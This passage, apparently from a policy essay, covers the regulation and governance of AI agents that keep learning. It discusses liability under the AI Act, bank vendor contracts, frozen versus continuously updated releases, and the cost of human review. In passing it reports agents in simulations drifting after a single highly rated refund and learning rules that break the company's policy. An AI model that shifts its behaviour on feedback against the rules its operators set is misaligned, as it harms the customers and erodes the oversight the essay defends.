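Under the AI Act, the provider is responsible for the conformity assessment. Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system. This rule is easy to apply when a customer rewrites the software. It is harder to apply when an agent changes because the customer's clerks corrected it, since the provider designed the process that turned their corrections into new rules. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that agents widen the gaps in what model providers, system providers and the companies using the systems know about one another's work.

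Contracts can settle some of this. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), written for banks, recommends stating an agent's limits in testable terms. For example, a bank might let a customer-service agent answer questions about accounts but not issue refunds. Any increase in the agent's access or autonomy would go through a formal change process. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* warns that vendors may change the underlying model while the contract stays the same, and advises banks to include terms on notice of such changes and liability for harmful actions.

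A contract with a vendor doesn't remove a company's duties to its own customers. Steptoe makes this point about banks, whose obligations under consumer law are the same whether or not they use AI. Retailer A would similarly owe a shopper whatever its policy promised, even if the firm's agent had learned a different rule. The retailer could try to recover the cost from the firm, but it would need the version log to show which change caused the mistake and who approved it.

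### Frozen releases or continuous learning

A frozen release doesn't change until a tested version replaces it, so the firm's test results apply to the agent that shoppers use. It also prevents a single highly rated refund from changing the agent's behaviour overnight, as happened in Shao and colleagues' simulation. An auditor can reconstruct a decision more easily because thousands of claims went through the same version. But if the firm rents the model, it needs the host to promise not to change it.

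However, a frozen agent keeps making mistakes after the world changes. In Akhtyamov's medium-difficulty tests, the frozen system wrongly flagged between 27% and 37% of harmless cases after the rules changed, compared with about 2% for the correct version. When only the ownership threshold changed, a simulated engineer who installed the repair after 2,000 cases allowed 295 extra errors, while the gated automatic system allowed 82. In the hardest condition, the engineer did better, allowing 408 extra errors while the automatic system allowed 500. These comparisons depend heavily on the assumed delay, and a good team might respond much faster.

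FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another US bank regulator, has asked how its examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption from controlled experiments. The agency suggests that banks may need room to test and improve new technology before using it in critical systems.

In Hindustan Times, Bansal proposes keeping the learning loop but having a person approve every change. This works for a few important changes, but not for 1,000 variants that change daily. Those would need 30,000 approvals a month, which at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or about 16 full-time reviewers. Five minutes is also hardly enough to judge a new fraud rule.

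The firm can instead update different parts of the agent on different schedules. A shopper's new address can go into memory immediately, since it affects only that shopper. Rules about whom to pay can wait for a release every ten days, and changes to the weights can wait longer because nobody can review them line by line. An urgent fraud rule might take effect at once if it only sends suspicious claims to staff. Honest shoppers would wait longer for their money, but the firm could remove the rule the next day without recovering any payments.
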